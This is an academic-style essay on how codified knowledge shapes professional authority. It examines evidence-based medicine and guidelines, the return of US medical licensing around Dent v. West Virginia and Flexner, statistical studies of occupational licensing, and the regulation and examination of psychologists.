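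A guideline committee starts with a question, such as whether to give steroids after a head injury. Reviewers search for every trial that addressed it, downgrade the weak ones and combine the rest. The committee then writes a recommendation and usually grades the evidence behind it. The decision on steroids is easy if they cause three extra deaths in every hundred patients. But if a drug prevents one stroke in a hundred patients and makes ten of them dizzy, the committee has to judge whether preventing the stroke justifies the dizziness. *Personalized Medicine, Disruptive Innovation, and “Trailblazer” Guidelines* makes the general point that even a careful committee needs funding and subjective judgements from several interested groups.

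Before a written recommendation exists, only another specialist can easily challenge a surgeon's order for steroids. Once it exists, a ward pharmacist, a hospital manager, an insurer or a patient's lawyer can compare the order with the text. Pope (2003) points out in *Resisting evidence* that policymakers, purchasers and administrators liked guidelines for this reason, notably in the United States, where insurers and the government wanted to contain costs. Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues (2010), in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, went further and converted five guidelines into rules for critiquing physicians' prescriptions.

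An outsider can establish only that the doctor departed from the recommendation. It takes some medical knowledge to recognize that a patient whose adrenal glands have failed needs steroids whether or not he has a head injury.

### A campaign from the edge of medicine

Pope traces the movement to a lecture by the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, published in 1972, in which he argued that much medical practice was useless or harmful and that randomised trials could identify the treatments that worked. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, had little prestige among doctors who treated individuals. In the 1980s a group associated with McMaster University in Canada, including David Sackett, tried to apply epidemiological methods to the care of individual patients.

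One of the group, Brian Haynes, recalled asking a lecturer for the evidence behind a Freudian concept of mental illness. The lecturer answered that he was there to pass on the content, not to defend it, and admitted that he did not believe it himself. Medical schools were thus teaching codified knowledge that examiners could test students on, without any assurance that it was true.

In 1992 the movement's working group announced a "new paradigm" in a leading American medical journal. Wieringa, Engebretsen and colleagues (2017), in *Has evidence‐based medicine ever been modern?*, quote the opening, which plays down intuition, unsystematic experience and "pathophysiologic rationale" as sufficient grounds for a decision. Pathophysiologic rationale includes the kind of reasoning that had led doctors to give steroids to head-injury patients, and it is what sociologists such as Abbott meant by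 abstract knowledge. The movement therefore added to medicine's codified knowledge while lowering the standing of some of its abstract knowledge. A doctor can follow the rule about steroids without knowing why the drug does harm. On Abbott's theory, medicine should then become easier for other professions to invade, unless trial statistics can serve as the new abstraction.

Sackett and his colleagues later gave a milder definition, which combined the best external evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's choice.

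Traynor argues that the campaign for evidence-based medicine fits Jamous and Peloille's generalisation about reform, since a low-status specialty promoted it and established clinicians resisted by claiming expertise that no rule could capture. The fit is good but not perfect. Health departments in Britain and the United States also adopted the cause, much as the French government had adopted the laboratory doctors' cause in 1958. It is hard to say how far the epidemiologists would have got without them.

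### The surgeon's hands

Pope studied 34 surgeons who treated women with urinary incontinence. Twenty-nine worked in England and five in the United States, and all but two held senior posts. She wanted to learn why surgeons' practice varied, and had not designed the research around evidence-based medicine. Many told her that hunches guided their work. One, who trained others, said that placing the stitches in a particular operation was "all in the feel". Another had read a textbook description of a procedure and found that he could not really do it that way.

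The surgeons also had arguments against relying on trials. Researchers often exclude patients with several illnesses, and these surgeons saw many such patients. Two surgeons may use the same name for noticeably different procedures, so a trial of the named operation averages over both. And a surgeon might get better results with the operation that did worse in the trial because he is good at it.

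The last argument may well be true of some surgeons, but it assumes that a surgeon can tell which operation he is good at. Suppose he performs each of two operations twenty times a year, and one succeeds in 80 per cent of his patients and the other in 90 per cent. By chance, the worse operation will do at least as well as the better one in about one year out of four. He could get a firmer answer by recording his results over many years, but then he would be defending his judgement with the kind of explicit evidence the movement wanted. When published studies conflicted, the surgeons mostly fell back on their own experience instead.

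Stirrat, an emeritus professor of obstetrics and gynaecology, was blunter about his own side of medicine, writing that surgical practice had depended far too much on the "individualism and self belief of its main exponents". But he thought surgeons had some valid reasons, as well as spurious ones, for their lack of enthusiasm for trials.

Pope reads the surgeons' talk as a defence of their position against a rival segment of the profession, but she doesn't think it was only that. Bodies vary, equipment differs, and surgeons have to deal with bleeding that the textbook doesn't cover. She also repeats Freidson's warning that tacit knowledge is a weak defence when politicians and payers ask doctors to account for themselves. Doctors faced the same dilemma in the French case, but trials have made the demand for an account much harder to put off.

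### Nurses, rules and experience

Nurses started from a weaker position than doctors, and codification could improve it. Traynor found that both doctors and nurses protested that evidence could not capture the subtle expertise of daily practice, but that nurses, as members of an emerging profession, were more enthusiastic about having their work formalised.

In *The Gold Standard*, Timmermans and Berg (2003) discuss a catalogue, developed by nurses at the University of Iowa in the 1990s, that described some 486 nursing interventions in meticulous detail. Interviews with the developers suggested that they worried that hospital administrators could not see what nurses did. Nurses may gain a good deal from a list that shows their work to the person who sets the budget, even if it later helps that person hand some of their tasks to cheaper staff. Surgeons gain little from such a list because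 nobody doubts that they do something important. So the effect of codification on an occupation's authority probably depends on how much authority the occupation already had, which the ratio of indeterminacy to technicality leaves out.

Traynor and colleagues held three focus groups in 2008 to find out how nurses described their decisions. The 26 participants were registered nurses taking specialist courses at a London university. Eight worked in cancer care, eight in safeguarding children, and ten in reproductive and sexual health. They had qualified about ten years earlier on average. The researchers asked the nurses what influenced their clinical decisions, and had prompts in reserve about research, instinct and what to do when research and experience disagreed. They then analysed how the nurses built up and corrected each other's accounts.

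When a nurse spoke of instinct, the others tended to qualify the idea. One nurse in the sexual health group called instinct a dangerous basis for a decision, but ended up accepting it as clinical expertise put together quickly. The nurses qualified guidelines too. One in the safeguarding group mentioned the national guideline against sponging a feverish child with tepid water. She felt she could tell parents that sponging was not recommended but could not forbid it, and she thought it sometimes helped. In both kinds of discussion, the nurses ultimately relied on experience to decide when to distrust a hunch and when to bend a rule.

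This let them avoid both halves of the dilemma. They could appeal to rules against a careless colleague and to experience against a rigid manager. But appeals to experience also became very hard to challenge, because experience could justify either following a guideline or ignoring it. The arithmetic about the surgeon's two operations applies to nurses as well. The nurses themselves worried less about rules than about workload, which Jamous and Peloille's theory barely addresses. Their workload left them no time to follow up a suspicion.

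Focus groups cannot show how often these nurses departed from guidelines, or whether doing so helped their patients. People present themselves carefully in front of colleagues, and nurses on a university course are more practised than most at talking like professionals. Traynor and colleagues accept these limits. They treated the talk as a performance of professional identity and took little interest in whether it matched practice on the wards. Their study is therefore good evidence of how nurses justify authority, but it provides almost none about whether the justification is sound.

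### Who writes the guidelines, and who follows them

Wieringa and colleagues cite observational studies in which most everyday clinical decisions rested on tacit knowledge shaped by past cases, colleagues and local circumstances. Pope notes that studies in the 1990s kept finding that research failed to reach everyday practice, although evidence-based medicine was already official policy.

More recent interviews suggest that doctors both use and resent guidelines. Some of the French kidney specialists in *Nephrologists’ perception of the French national guidelines in nephrology* found the national guidelines clear and useful. Another found them slightly prescriptive and feared that doctors might one day lose the power to decide on treatment. The 2026 study *General practitioners and management control through guidelines* adds that guidelines for family doctors are also used to ration care,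 so a doctor who departs from one may be resisting budget limits rather than disputing the evidence.

Even an exact rate of compliance would be hard to interpret. If a guideline recommends a drug and doctors follow it for 70 patients in 100, the other 30 may include some who refused the drug, some for whom a second illness makes it dangerous, and some whose doctor never read the guideline. Only the cases with a second illness involve the kind of judgement that Champy defends, and the rate would not show whether the doctors judged those cases well.

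According to Wieringa and colleagues, guideline developers usually understand trials very well but still reach different conclusions, often because they hold different values. Experts have argued over breast screening and over statins for people at low risk. Guideline developers also depend on what researchers choose to publish. Recommendations on the flu drug Tamiflu and on giving the antidepressant paroxetine to adolescents were reversed after other researchers obtained and reinterpreted unpublished data.

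The movement's supporters thus agreed more firmly on a method than on its results, and examiners can test whether candidates have learned a method. Sackett and a colleague defined the core skill as tracking down evidence, appraising it critically and incorporating it into practice. Independent markers could agree on whether a candidate had noticed that a trial lost half its patients, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether she had applied a sound trial wisely to an eighty-year-old with four other diseases. Doctors who appraise trials well do not necessarily give better care. By the movement's own standard, testing whether they do would mean teaching the skill to a randomly chosen group of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Pope's interviews and Traynor's focus groups were not designed to test this.

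### The profession and the individual doctor

Doctors still hold their licences, and committees on which they sit write many of the rules, although the simplest reading of Jamous and Peloille implies that this codification should have left them with much less authority. One explanation is that doctors have both individual authority, the right to decide what to do for the patient in front of them, and collective authority, the profession's right to decide what counts as good treatment. When neurosurgeons and trial researchers agree on a rule against steroids, the surgeon on call loses that choice, and the profession makes it for every hospital.

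In *Clinical autonomy, individual and collective*, David Armstrong (2002) suggests that governments have less reason to impose outside constraints if doctors can show that they already provide the care that science supports. But this defence, he argues, works only if the profession disciplines its own members into accepting outside support for their decisions. Armstrong studied how British family doctors changed their clinical behaviour and found that they had another source of authority in the idea of patient-centred care. A doctor who says that she treats the person and not the average can decline a guideline without sounding backward. This protects her own discretion but weakens the profession's claim that all its members follow the evidence.

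Jamous and Peloille applied their ratio to whole occupations, so it cannot show judgement moving from the wards to a committee of doctors. Timmermans and Berg similarly argue that standards redefine what autonomy means, rather than simply adding or removing skill.

Weisz, Cambrosio and colleagues (2007), in *The emergence of clinical practice guidelines*, argue that guidelines arose because a confluence of circumstances mobilised many different groups, and not mainly because of collective self-protection or administrative cost-cutting. This is a fair objection to Armstrong's reading as a history, but a weaker objection to the claim that the profession benefited, since a profession can benefit from guidelines without having produced them for that purpose.

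Whether the medical profession benefited seems to vary by country. *Participation of National Medical Associations in quality improvement activities* describes German medical chambers as heavily involved in quality improvement, while the national associations in Britain and the United States had little or no part in it. Doctors have collectively gained where specialist societies write the rules and insurers defer to them, although most of the gain goes to the academics and specialists on the committees. Where insurers enforce only the recommendations that save money, the profession has given outsiders a means of control. France tried enforceable guidelines, the *références médicales opposables*, with somewhat disappointing results.

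Weisz and colleagues also point out that regulators of medical quality traditionally relied on standardising credentials. A licensing exam tests a doctor once, before she starts work, whereas a guideline can be used to check her decisions for the rest of her career. If guidelines covered every case, a health ministry might reasonably ask why it needed the exam. But they don't, so it still needs doctors who will notice, for example, that a patient with a head injury also has adrenal failure.

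## American medicine and the return of licensing before 1910

American doctors lost their legal standing and had to win it back, while French and British doctors kept theirs throughout the disputes over rules and judgement. Most states licensed doctors in the 1820s, hardly any enforced a licensing law by the Civil War, and every state had one again by 1900. If knowledge has to come before licensing, American doctors should have acquired knowledge they had lacked before the licensing laws were repealed, and done so before the laws returned.

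### Licences lost and regained

Early on, doctors lost little by practising without a licence. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, note that private medical societies issued licences before the states had medical boards, and that treating patients without a licence was not a crime. However, an unlicensed doctor could not sue for an unpaid fee.

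In the 1830s and 1840s, one state legislature after another repealed its medical licensing laws. New York did so in 1844. Much of the pressure came from followers of Samuel Thomson, a New Hampshire farmer who sold families the right to use his patented system of herbs and steam baths. They called licensing a monopoly and said that ordinary people could treat themselves. Orthodox doctors, who called themselves regular physicians, could hardly answer by pointing to their results. In 1830, a regular physician might treat pneumonia by bleeding the patient and giving him calomel, a mercury compound that could loosen his teeth.

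Those doctors already had medical schools, textbooks and diplomas. They lost their licences despite having codified knowledge, though such weak licences may not have been worth much effort to defend.

Medical licensing laws returned quickly. In *Specialization and Regulation*, Law and Kim (2004) count five states that passed their first such law before the 1870s, fifteen in the 1870s, twenty-two in the 1880s and the last six in the 1890s. The new laws were also stricter. Most barred anyone without a licence from practising and had a state board enforce the rule.

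### What doctors could treat, and what they disagreed about

A good doctor in 1880 could do more for his patients than a doctor two generations earlier, but not much more. He could vaccinate against smallpox, treat malaria with quinine, relieve pain with opium and help some failing hearts with digitalis. Ether and chloroform let surgeons operate without causing agony, and some surgeons had begun to use antiseptics. He could not cure tuberculosis, pneumonia, typhoid or diphtheria, which killed a large share of his patients.

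Medical science was advancing faster than treatment. West Virginia passed its licensing law on 15 March 1882. Nine days later, Robert Koch announced in Berlin that he had found the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, but doctors had no drug that could kill it in patients until the 1940s. An effective treatment for diphtheria, an antitoxin made from horse serum, arrived in the mid-1890s, after nearly all the states had passed licensing laws.

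Doctors also belonged to rival schools. Homeopaths followed the German physician Samuel Hahnemann, who believed that a substance which causes a symptom in a healthy person will cure it in a sick one, and that dilution makes the remedy stronger. A homeopath might dilute a substance a hundredfold, thirty times in a row. Twelve such dilutions reduce it by a factor of 10²⁴, which in practice leaves no molecule of an ordinary dose in the bottle. Eclectics, whose main centre was Cincinnati, rejected bleeding and mercury and relied mostly on plant medicines. Regular doctors despised both groups, and from 1847 the American Medical Association's code of ethics barred its members from consulting with them.

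The homeopaths' theory was wrong, but their patients avoided the toxic calomel that regular physicians prescribed. A layman comparing two neighbours' recoveries in 1850 could reasonably have preferred the homeopath.

Students at all three kinds of school learned much the same anatomy, physiology, chemistry and midwifery, and used most of the same names for diseases. The fiercest dispute was over what to give the patient.

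### Dr Dent's diploma

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the legal argument for the new licences in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). According to the opinion, Dent, an eclectic, had practised in Newburg since 1876 and made a good living. The law of 1882 gave him three ways to keep practising. He could show a diploma from a reputable medical college "in the school of medicine" to which he belonged, swear that he had practised in the state for ten years before March 1881, or pass an examination by members of the State Board of Health.

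Dent presented a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati. The two board members for his district returned it, saying the college did not meet the board's definition of "reputable". He had practised for too few years to qualify by experience, and he did not take the exam. He kept practising without a certificate, and a jury convicted him. The judge fined him fifty dollars, the smallest fine the statute allowed.

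His lawyer argued that a professional practice was property, like a house, and that the state had taken it without due process of law. He quoted two earlier opinions by Justice Stephen Field. In those cases the Court had struck down laws that barred people from their professions unless they swore an oath about their past conduct and, under one of the laws, their past sympathies. The cases involved a Catholic priest in Missouri and a lawyer who had sat in the Confederate Congress.

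Field himself wrote the opinion in Dent's case and ruled against Dent. He agreed that the right to continue in a profession had value and that a state could not take it away arbitrarily, but held that a state could impose conditions to protect the public from ignorance and fraud. Even a difficult requirement was valid if it suited the occupation and a person could meet it through reasonable study. The oaths had failed because they had nothing to do with whether a man could preach or argue a case.

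Field then explained why medicine in particular justified such a requirement. Medicine dealt with "subtle and mysterious influences" on life and health, and a physician had to understand drugs and the whole body, detect disease and prescribe the right remedy. Anyone might need a physician, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" he had, so patients had to rely on a licence from somebody competent to judge. Field added that a state could impose further conditions on established doctors as knowledge advanced, and so rejected the argument that Dent's years in practice protected him.

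Much of this anticipates Larson and Champy, who also started from clients' inability to judge the service. But that inability proves only that clients need guidance. Someone must still show that physicians know better, and Field simply accepted the profession's claim that they did. He wrote that a physician could "prescribe appropriate remedies", but the schools disagreed about which remedies were appropriate. He cited no evidence that licensed doctors cured more people, and his legal test did not require any.

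The West Virginia statute relied on knowledge even less than Justice Field's opinion in Dent v. West Virginia suggests. Someone with eleven years of practice and no training could get a certificate by swearing to those years, while Dent, with six years of practice and a diploma, could not. Legislators commonly make such concessions because established practitioners would otherwise fight the bill, but this one is hard to defend as a way of protecting the public from ignorance.

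Field answered the charge that the board was arbitrary by saying that the state courts could correct an unfair decision, and that Dent could hardly complain about an exam he had not taken. That seems reasonable as law, but it offered little comfort to an eclectic, who had to convince his examiners that he was qualified to practice medicine in "all its departments" even if they believed eclectic medicine was nonsense.

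The decision settled the constitutional question. When another doctor challenged a state's power to set medical qualifications in 1903, Justice Brewer wrote for the Court that this power was "not open to question". The University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr* introduces the historian James Mohr's book on the case. Mohr calls the West Virginia statute the first effective medical licensing law and argues that the Court ratified the deliberate creation of a new profession, licensed physicians. If he is right, the law did more than recognise an existing profession.

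### Examining the sciences and leaving out the treatments

A board that wanted to examine every doctor in a state had to decide how to handle questions about treatment. Asked how to treat pneumonia, a regular might answer with brandy and quinine, and a homeopath with phosphorus diluted until no molecule of it remained. Examiners from each school would fail the other's candidates, and in the 1880s neither could have produced a trial to support their marking. The two schools would have agreed on anatomy, such as the number of lobes in the right lung.

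New York's law of 1890 set up three boards, one for each school. All candidates answered the same questions on subjects such as anatomy, physiology, chemistry, surgery and obstetrics. For therapeutics, the study of treatment, each candidate answered questions written by his own school's board. Texas went further in 1907 and created a single board whose exam covered the sciences, diagnosis and surgery but omitted therapeutics.

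The Texas law applied to healers who used no drugs. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ira Collins v. State of Texas* (1912), an osteopath objected to being treated as a doctor. The Court replied that he practised what at least purported to be a healing art, and that the state could set conditions to make sure he was competent at it.

These exams rest on the argument that if an occupation's rival schools share a foundation, the state can examine candidates on that foundation and leave the rest to the schools. The medical boards did not have to choose between schools, as an examiner in a preparadigmatic field would, because the schools largely agreed on the foundation despite their other disagreements. The argument also helped politically, because homeopaths and eclectics, who had friends in the legislatures, could support a law that did not let regulars fail them for their beliefs.

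A foundation exam gives patients some protection. A doctor who knows anatomy is less likely to cut an artery by mistake, and one who can recognise smallpox can isolate the patient, whatever treatment he prescribes. In the 1920s some states made this principle explicit by requiring all kinds of healers to pass the same basic science exam before applying to their own board.

But patients mostly pay for treatment. By 1900 a candidate could identify diphtheria, describe its bacterium, pass the exam and then refuse to give antitoxin, although that treatment had become the most important thing for a doctor to know about the disease. An exam that left out therapeutics because nobody could settle the disputes in 1885 allowed doctors to practice on a known error fifteen years later. Giving each school its own therapeutics exam had the same fault, since each school went on certifying its own answer.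 Both methods suit a dispute that nobody can yet resolve, but somebody has to notice when the evidence resolves it.

It also depends on the shared subjects being relevant to the disputed part of the work. Physiology plainly matters to a surgeon. In 1890 it was less obvious that a student's care of a child with pneumonia could be judged from his chemistry marks, and the boards had not checked whether it could.

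### Flexner and the closing schools

Law and Kim describe how bacteriology and other new biological sciences became part of a physician's training before doctors could treat many of the diseases they now understood. Most American medical schools taught these sciences badly, if at all. Doctors owned many of the schools where they taught, and these schools depended on students' fees and rejected few applicants who could pay.

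Abraham Flexner, who later told social workers that they lacked the attributes of a profession, inspected the schools for the Carnegie Foundation. He was a former headmaster with no medical training. He visited all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada and checked their admission requirements and whether they enforced them, the number and training of their teachers, their sources of money, the contents of their laboratories, and whether students had access to patients in a hospital. In his 1910 report, he measured the schools against Johns Hopkins. He wanted students to complete at least two years of college science before they entered, then spend two years in laboratories under full-time scientists and two years in a hospital that the school controlled. He thought thirty-one schools would be enough for the United States.

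Flexner also argued that anyone who proposes to treat disease must first be able to recognise it, and so needs the same scientific training whatever he believes about remedies. But he expected that training to end the medical sects, because students who had learned to ask for evidence would also ask for evidence of their own school's doctrine. Homeopathic colleges had already fallen from twenty-two in 1900 to fifteen by the time of his tour. The decline fits his theory, though small schools were also finding laboratories too expensive.

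The number of American medical schools was falling faster before Flexner's report came out in 1910 than afterwards. It fell from about 160 in 1906 to about 130 in 1910, or seven or eight a year, and then to 85 by 1920, or four or five a year. The American Medical Association had set up a council on medical education in 1904, which inspected and graded schools before Flexner did, and a state board could refuse to examine graduates of a school with a poor grade. The report, which popular accounts often credit with closing the bad schools, did help, and foundations later used Flexner's standard to decide which schools to fund. He may also have contributed to some of the earlier closures, since a weak school might have preferred to close rather than have him describe it.

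The standard also did harm that had little to do with science. Flexner thought only two of the seven medical schools for Black students, Howard and Meharry, were worth developing, and the other five had closed by the early 1920s. White hospitals and medical schools turned most Black doctors away, so patients in many places lost a doctor and did not get a better one.

American medicine got its licences first, and the standardised scientific training that now seems to justify them mostly came later. Licensing boards helped bring about that training because they could refuse graduates whose schools had not changed. It is less clear whether the case supports the claim that an occupation needs codified knowledge to win authority. Doctors in 1880 shared a written body of anatomy and diagnosis, but so did doctors in 1840, when licences were disappearing, so shared knowledge alone cannot explain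 why licensing returned.

### Did specialised knowledge predict licensing?

Law and Kim tried to explain the return of licensing with statistics on eleven occupations from 1880 to 1930. They asked whether states passed these laws because customers could no longer judge what they were buying or because practitioners wanted fewer competitors. They favour the first explanation, arguing that science grew more specialised, people moved to cities, and patients who had once known their doctor's reputation now had to choose among strangers.

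They combined the dates of the state laws with census counts taken every ten years, and followed each state until it licensed a given occupation. Their equation was:

log[P / (1 − P)] = λ + θU + π(L/N) + ρ(L/N)²

P is the probability that a state adopts the law by a given census, U is the share of its people who live in towns, and L/N is the number of people in the occupation relative to the state's population. The squared term allows for the possibility that very large groups are harder to organise. A positive θ means that more urban states licensed sooner, and a positive π means that states with more practitioners licensed sooner.

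Both were positive when Law and Kim pooled the eleven occupations. The estimate for urbanisation was 1.52, so a state that was ten percentage points more urban had about 16 per cent higher odds of adopting a law. That would raise a 20 per cent chance to between 22 and 23 per cent. When each occupation was analysed separately, the link with urbanisation was significant only for architects, lawyers, physicians and vets, and it was weak for physicians. Law and Kim describe the other seven estimates as positive but not significant, yet four of them (barbers, beauticians, engineers and plumbers) are negative in their basic results.

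The number of practitioners was a significant predictor for eight of the eleven. Law and Kim also estimated whether an occupation grew more slowly once a state had licensed it. The results for six of the occupations are as follows:

| Occupation | States with a law by 1910 (of the later 48) | Did more urban states license earlier? | Did licensing slow growth in numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 48 | Yes, weakly | Yes |
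| Dentists | 42 | No clear link | Yes |
| Registered nurses | 23 | No clear link | No clear effect |
| Barbers | At least 13 | No clear link | No clear effect |
| Architects | 7 | Yes, weakly | Yes |
| Engineers | 1 | No clear link | No clear effect |

Engineers are a difficult case for the view that abstract knowledge led to licensing. An engineer in 1910 could correctly calculate the load on a bridge from general principles, while most physicians had no equally reliable basis for their prescriptions. Yet at least thirteen states licensed barbers and only one licensed engineers. Law and Kim attribute this to who hired the practitioner. Engineers mostly worked for firms, whose managers often knew some engineering, while a patient chose his own doctor and could die of a bad choice. This is a good explanation, but it makes the buyer's ignorance important and the practitioner's knowledge only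 one factor. Architects fit it poorly, as Law and Kim admit, because their clients were often firms too and licensing still slowed the profession's growth.

None of the equations includes a measure of knowledge. Law and Kim show that the number of scientific periodicals in four countries rose from 30 in 1780 to 793 in 1900, but they do not use this count in their estimates. It could not have explained why one state acted before another, since doctors in Ohio and Nebraska could read the same journals. Law and Kim use urbanisation as a proxy for how often people bought services from strangers, but it may also reflect richer governments, more newspapers, or doctors who lived close enough to hold meetings.

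### The case for occupational power

Carollo and colleagues studied the same question using a much larger set of laws, covering more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. For the years up to 1940, they too found that states where an occupation was larger tended to regulate it earlier. But after they controlled for size and other differences between states, more urban states were slightly slower to regulate, the opposite of what Law and Kim found. On this evidence, large urban states acted early mainly because they had more practitioners.

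They also collected the founding dates of state professional associations in nine occupations. The chance that a state regulated an occupation rose by about 20 percentage points within five years of an association's founding, with no unusual rise beforehand. National associations had no such direct effect. Customers' needs can't easily explain this timing, since patients' ability to judge care did not suddenly decline in the year nurses organised.

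Carollo and colleagues name six occupations in which regulation clearly rose after a state association formed, but physicians are not among them. They found no effect for civil engineers, whose national society at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states. That opposition may explain the table's entry for engineers at least as well as Law and Kim's account does. An occupation with plenty of codified knowledge may go unlicensed because its leaders do not want licensing.

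Carollo and colleagues found that occupations facing more competition from immigrants were also more likely to win regulation, even when they were no larger than others. They estimated this competition by predicting where immigrants would settle and what work they would do, based on the choices of earlier arrivals from the same countries.

They also measured something closer to knowledge, using written job descriptions to score each occupation on how hard its tasks are to learn. Among the occupations that at least one state regulated before 1951, states tended to regulate those with more complex tasks earlier. So the difficulty of the work seems to have influenced which occupations states chose. But the job descriptions date from decades after the first laws, and work can take years to learn without resting on settled theory, as homeopathy did.

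The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict many of the same things. A large occupation can lobby harder, but it also serves more customers who might be cheated, and it spreads the fixed cost of a board over more licences. Slower entry and higher fees could result from a cartel or from quacks leaving the market. An association may want to raise its members' incomes while sincerely believing that its rivals are killing people. Both papers repeat a story in which a governor asks a trade's spokesman whether he wants to protect the public or create a monopoly, and the spokesman replies that they are interested in "a little of each". Carollo and colleagues suspect that the story may be apocryphal.

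### Stricter rules and deaths

Evidence of better care would distinguish the two explanations, since a cartel does not need to improve care. Law and Kim scored each state's medical law from 0 to 7, with a point for each requirement, such as a state board, an exam, a four-year degree or two years of college before medical school. They compared the scores with death rates between 1900 and 1930. States with stricter laws had lower infant and maternal death rates and fewer deaths from appendicitis. They did not have fewer deaths from cancer, which doctors of any quality could do little about. One would expect this pattern if the rules produced better doctors.

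The estimates are large enough to warrant caution. Each extra requirement was associated with about one fewer maternal death per 1,000 births, when the national rate was roughly seven. It is difficult to believe that a single clause in a licensing law prevented a seventh of such deaths. Law and Kim controlled for lasting differences between states, and for income, urbanisation and the number of doctors, but the controls they list for these estimates do not include the year. Infant deaths fell across the whole country as the laws became stricter, partly because milk and water became cleaner. The estimate for infants could therefore include some of the effect of cleaner milk and water, though the appendicitis result is harder to explain by causes other than licensing.

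Even if the estimates are right, they apply to the rules as a whole. When Law and Kim examined each requirement separately, they found that requiring two years of college and requiring a four-year degree each reduced the number of doctors, while the exam had no detectable effect. By 1926–41, medical schools were accepting about 60 per cent of applicants, and about 96 per cent of candidates passed the licensing exam. Law and Kim suggest that the schools had learned to turn away people whom the boards would have rejected. If so, the exam may have worked mostly as a threat, and since almost everyone passed, the results were little help in predicting which doctors would do better work.

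## Psychotherapy and licensing among rival schools

American medical boards could leave treatment out of their exams because homeopaths and regular doctors agreed about anatomy. Psychotherapy, the treatment of mental distress mainly by talking, is a harder case because its schools disagree about what is wrong with the patient as well as what to do about it. If a woman is terrified of lifts, a behaviour therapist thinks she has learned the fear and can unlearn it by riding in lifts until it fades. A psychoanalyst suspects the lift stands for something else, perhaps from her childhood. A follower of the psychologist Carl Rogers offers warmth and close attention, and trusts her to work it out. The field is preparadigmatic by Kuhn's standard, yet every American state licenses psychologists, many of whom practise psychotherapy.

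### The contest for personal problems

Abbott's longest example of occupations fighting over work is the American contest over "personal problems", such as chronic worry, grief and unhappy marriages. In the mid-nineteenth century, people who sought help with these troubles outside the family usually went to a minister. Ministers had an elaborate theology, but it mostly concerned salvation, and they had no separate account of why one parishioner was miserable and another was not.

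After the Civil War, neurologists took over much of this work. In 1869 the New York neurologist George Beard described "neurasthenia", a supposed exhaustion of nervous energy, which he later blamed on modern strains such as the telegraph. The diagnosis covered insomnia, headaches, hopelessness and many other symptoms. A neurologist might attribute a bank clerk's weeping at his desk to depleted nerves and prescribe rest, rich food or mild electric currents. Nobody had measured this nervous energy or shown that electricity restored it.

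The clergy tried to win back the work of treating personal problems. In 1906 Elwood Worcester, an Episcopal rector in Boston, opened a clinic at Emmanuel Church, where clergymen counselled nervous patients after doctors had examined them. The idea spread to other cities, but it faded after prominent doctors turned against it. In Abbott's account, the clergy lost because they never built an academic theory of personal problems. Ministers later trained in mental hospitals and learned to counsel in psychiatrists' terms.

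Psychiatrists, who had spent most of the nineteenth century running asylums, won the contest. Adolf Meyer, the most influential of them, taught that mental illness was a failure to adjust to one's circumstances, so insanity and ordinary unhappiness differed only in degree. Doctors who had treated only the severely ill could now claim to be qualified to advise on truancy or a bad marriage. Freud's theory, which he presented to Americans in lectures in 1909, supplied a method in which the patient's talk was both the treatment and the evidence for the diagnosis.

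None of these groups had controlled trials, but their theories still helped them persuade people that sleeplessness, drinking and a failing marriage were the same kind of trouble, and advise them whom to see about it. Clients could hardly check the results, since low spirits often lift no matter whom one consults. But the case does not isolate the effect of abstraction, because psychiatrists were also licensed doctors at a time when medicine's prestige was rising fast. A minister with an equally good theory might still have lost to them.

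### From a protected title to a licence

Psychologists entered this market in large numbers only after the Second World War, when veterans' hospitals needed more therapists than psychiatry could supply. Connecticut passed the first law regulating psychologists, a certification law, in 1945, though sources disagree on its type and date. *Its Role in the History of Psychology Licensure*, a history by the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards, gives 1945 but calls the law licensure. The Connecticut Psychological Association's *Important moments in CPA history* gives the same year and describes certification by a board of three psychologists. A 1980 law-review note, *State Regulation of Psychologists*, gives 1946 in its text but cites a 1945 act in its footnote.

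Some psychologists preferred such a law, which reserved only the title of psychologist. One argued in 1950 that nobody had yet defined psychologists' work well enough for a statute to bar everyone else from doing it.

Psychiatrists fought even these laws. In 1948 a New York senator proposed that only physicians should diagnose or treat mental disorders, which would have put most clinical psychologists out of business. The psychologists helped defeat the proposal, but in 1951 Governor Dewey vetoed their own bill, partly because medical organisations objected, and New York had no such law until 1956. At a symposium in 1950, psychologists said they wanted legislation mainly to protect the public, but admitted they also wanted to protect themselves.

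In 1977, Missouri became the fiftieth state to regulate psychologists, though several states, including New York and Maryland, still protected only the title. Coverage was briefly incomplete again in 1979, when the boards in Florida and South Dakota lapsed.

Missouri's first committee of psychologists had to decide which of about 968 applicants to license without an exam. According to *State Regulation of Psychologists*, the committee believed that competent practice required a core body of knowledge. It listed fifteen areas, including statistics, learning, perception and abnormal psychology, but not psychotherapy. The state granted about 670 licences, and the committee generally rejected people with counselling degrees from departments of education. A counsellor who had spent years learning to talk with distressed people could therefore be rejected for lacking courses in experimental psychology.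 The rule, which Missouri later repealed, shows that psychologists shared an academic science of behaviour but not a theory of treatment.

### What the national exam tests

The states soon moved from separate exams to a shared one. The Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP) dates from 1965, twenty years after Connecticut's law, and 66 jurisdictions in the United States and Canada now use it (Song, 2026, *Updates & Open Conversation about the EPPP*). The current compulsory exam is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. ASPPB plans to replace it in the autumn of 2027 with a version that also tests skills. The new exam would have 175 scored questions, some based on scenarios, audio or video.

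ASPPB's *Content Specifications for the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP)* (2026) allots 20 per cent of the new version to each of assessment, intervention, and ethical and professional practice. The science of psychology and interpersonal relationships will each make up 15 per cent, and consultation and supervision 10. The outline names no school of therapy, but it includes "evidence-based theories and models of treatment" and knowledge of how well treatments compare. This goes further than the medical boards that left out treatment altogether. An examiner can ask what the trials of a therapy found without asking candidates to believe in it.

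ASPPB chooses the content of the EPPP by job analysis, a survey of practitioners. Almost 3,000 licensed psychologists took part in 2025, according to ASPPB's *Future EPPP Content Areas*. Respondents to such surveys rate how important each task is and how often they do it, and their ratings determine the exam's subjects and their weights. Psychologists who know a subject then write questions on it, a group refines them, and candidates answer each question unscored before it counts.

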